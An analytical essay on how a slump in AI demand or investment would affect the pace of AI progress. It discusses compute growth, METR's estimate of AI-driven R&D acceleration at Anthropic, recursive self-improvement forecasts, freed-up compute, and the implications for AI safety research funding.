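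The time horizons of the latest models are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That was far ahead of Cotra's January forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR has since said that its tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that progress is getting harder to measure.

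Since 2024 the horizon has doubled more than twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. If this acceleration is real, either research compute also began to grow more than twice as fast, as the formula would require, or something other than compute started to matter.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, so additional researchers make no difference. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress accelerates without more compute. They acknowledge that their model would stop being accurate once that began.

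An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from threefold to 1.73-fold a year, research labor would have to grow about fivefold a year to maintain the old pace. No company could hire and train people that fast for long, but AI agents might supply the labor.

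*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a better model does more research work, which raises total research effort and leads to a still better model. Progress accelerates only if each round yields a bigger improvement than the last. For example, it speeds up if a 10% improvement leads to one of 11%, but the effect fades if the next improvement is only 8%. Scarce compute would weaken the loop, because agents could propose more experiments than a company had chips to run.

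The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks this autumn examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On those figures, Anthropic would be advancing at only 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If a slump in compute growth halved the present pace, Anthropic would return to its speed of 2024 and most of 2025.

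These numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and only 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

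METR has also begun to test the effect of better models directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given one of two Claude models and asked to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. Participants with Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 made in eight. That is a large gain from a few months of AI progress, but the pilot tested only one task, which had a clear score. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with clear scores but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

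AI shows less progress on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of task that AI completes in real work. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If real research is more like this work than like METR's tests, AI will take longer to make up for missing compute than the Anthropic result suggests.

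Agents also need chips to run on, so AI labor depends on compute, unlike human labor. A company that lost a third of its chips would have to run fewer research agents as well as fewer experiments, unless it found ways to run them with less compute.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, better AI speeds up research, which becomes ten times as productive for the same compute over that period. If compute doubles every six months, the period lasts 18 months. Putting slower growth into Gan's equations gives about 22 months if compute doubles once a year, and 32 months if it doesn't grow at all. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, by contrast, halving compute growth doubles the time needed to reach any milestone, and progress with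 fixed compute eventually becomes very slow.

Gan chose the inputs to match a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so the 32 months are not a forecast. But the comparison shows that timing matters a lot. A funding slump might delay AI progress by years if it hit before AI could do most AI research, but only by months if it hit a little later.

### Algorithms that depend on scale

Even tireless AI researchers might achieve little with a fixed supply of chips if the best new algorithms only help in larger training runs. Suppose a method saves no compute in a small run, half in a run ten times as large, and three quarters in one a hundred times as large. A company limited to small runs would never benefit from the method, and might abandon it after a test showed no gain.

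Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised the effective value of training compute about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37. If part of that gain appeared only because companies were training bigger models at the same time, a slump would slow algorithmic progress more than the estimate suggests.

Davidson considers this possibility open after METR's work at Anthropic. METR expects no clear bottleneck in the coming year, which is some evidence against it, but Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout the period METR studied. A doubling of the pace of progress under those conditions shows that progress can accelerate without compute growing faster, but not what would happen if compute stopped growing. No frontier company has stopped adding compute for long enough to find out.

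### When customers leave chips free

In the short run, weaker demand can speed up research, because serving customers and doing research use the same chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half of them to serve customers. If customers use its models 20% less, serving them takes only 40 units, which leaves 60 for research instead of 50. If use stays flat while engineers halve the compute needed per answer, 25 units become free for research.

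The gain is small compared with the effect of slower growth. Suppose that weak demand also makes investors cautious, so that total compute grows 1.73-fold a year instead of threefold:

| | Research compute with strong demand | Research compute after the slump |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 60 |
| After one year | 150 | 104 |
| After two years | 450 | 180 |

After two years the laboratory has 300 units in total, so it would fall short of 450 even if it turned every customer away and used all its chips for research.

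In this example the slump laboratory is ahead for only four months. The advantage could last longer in practice, because data centers already under construction would still open. If total compute tripled for one more year before its growth slowed, the laboratory would stay ahead for about 16 months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress for a given quality of model, so the effect on progress is smaller than the effect on compute. Going from 50 units to 60 would speed up progress by about 10%, and having 180 units instead of 450 would slow it by 37%.

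A company that already spends most of its compute on research has less to gain from a drop in use. If Anthropic uses 30% of its compute to serve customers, in line with the estimate of less than a third, a 20% drop in use would free 6 of every 100 units of compute and raise research from 70 units to 76, an increase of about 9%.

In a long plateau, Anthropic might buy only the compute it has already ordered. Its commitments to 2030 correspond to spending growth of only about 25% a year, whereas its compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, Anthropic's compute would then grow 1.75-fold a year instead of 5.6-fold, and the proportional formula would put progress at about a third of its previous rate.

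But the plateau explains only part of that slowdown. Fourfold annual growth would take the first year's $71 billion to more than $1.1 trillion in two years, which is more than any plausible level of demand could support.

### Why scaling may slow without a crash

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would grow more slowly even if nothing went wrong. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. Larger increases also take longer. A company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four or five years.

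Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and using its results. At the time, OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay it until around 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase would by itself add less than two years, so most of the five-year delay must come from waits that accumulate over successive rounds of investment.

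Model training might not slow at first. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. It also listed reasons its argument for a slowdown could be wrong. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, governments could pay for construction in advance, and better forecasts of a model's value could let investors commit before seeing sales.

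Investors have committed a great deal of money before seeing sales, and OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. The slowdown had not begun by late 2026, but the largest projects are still under construction, and the argument about chip factories applies mainly to future spending.

If Epoch AI is right, a plateau in demand would slow progress less than a comparison with past growth implies, because progress would have slowed somewhat anyway. The plateau might also come just before investors decide whether to fund a long project. When a project takes four years, they have to believe in demand four years ahead, and a year of flat demand could be enough to stop it.

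### Whether a crash would delay advanced AI much

AI-safety writers were arguing about a crash long before OpenAI's revenue stalled. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written when investors valued OpenAI at about $260 billion, predicted that a bear market would force AI companies to make money. The companies would move people and chips from research to products such as customer-service bots, because an AI that does AI research earns nothing until it succeeds, and progress would slow as a result.

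The post predicted this turn toward profits within 12 to 18 months. That period has passed, and OpenAI still spends far more on research than it has left after paying to serve its customers. Products and research have also become harder to separate. Programming agents are among the best-selling AI products, and AI companies use the same agents in their own research. A developer under pressure to earn more would have good reason to keep improving them, though it might drop long-term projects that wouldn't lead to a product.

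One reader replied that frontier research could survive at rich technology companies such as Google, and that the United States and China would each pay for it rather than let the other win. This funding might still not cover the growth in compute that the formula requires.

Cheap chips from bankrupt cloud companies could help the surviving AI developers for a while. Renting twice as many chips for the same money would increase a developer's compute as much as about eight months of threefold annual growth. Developers with long contracts would benefit less, because they would still owe the old price on most of their capacity.

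Concentration could have a larger effect. Suppose three developers have 100 units of compute each, two fail, and the third takes over all their chips. The industry's total compute is unchanged, but the largest developer now has 300 units, as much as it would have had after a year of threefold growth. It could also hire the best researchers from the other two and avoid repeating experiments that all three used to run. A forecast based on total investment would not account for this. But with fewer rivals, the survivor might feel less need to hurry.

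The effect on AI safety is also disputed. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would weaken the companies politically, because executives short of money would find it harder to resist restrictions and journalists would turn against them. The public might instead lump together people who had warned about powerful AI and people who had oversold it. Politicians could then lose interest in regulating a technology that seemed to have failed, even if research continued inside a few large companies. Safety organizations could also lose donations if their donors' wealth is in AI shares.

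Within AI companies, safety teams would compete with other teams for the chips that customers no longer used. Gan's model starts with 5% of compute going to safety research. If the imaginary laboratory started with the same share and gave safety research all ten units freed by customers, safety research would have 15 units instead of 5, and on Gan's assumptions safety knowledge would accumulate about 37% faster. A company trying to reassure investors would more likely use those units to develop its next model. Slower progress would still give safety researchers more time before AI reached each new level of ability, provided that their funding continued.
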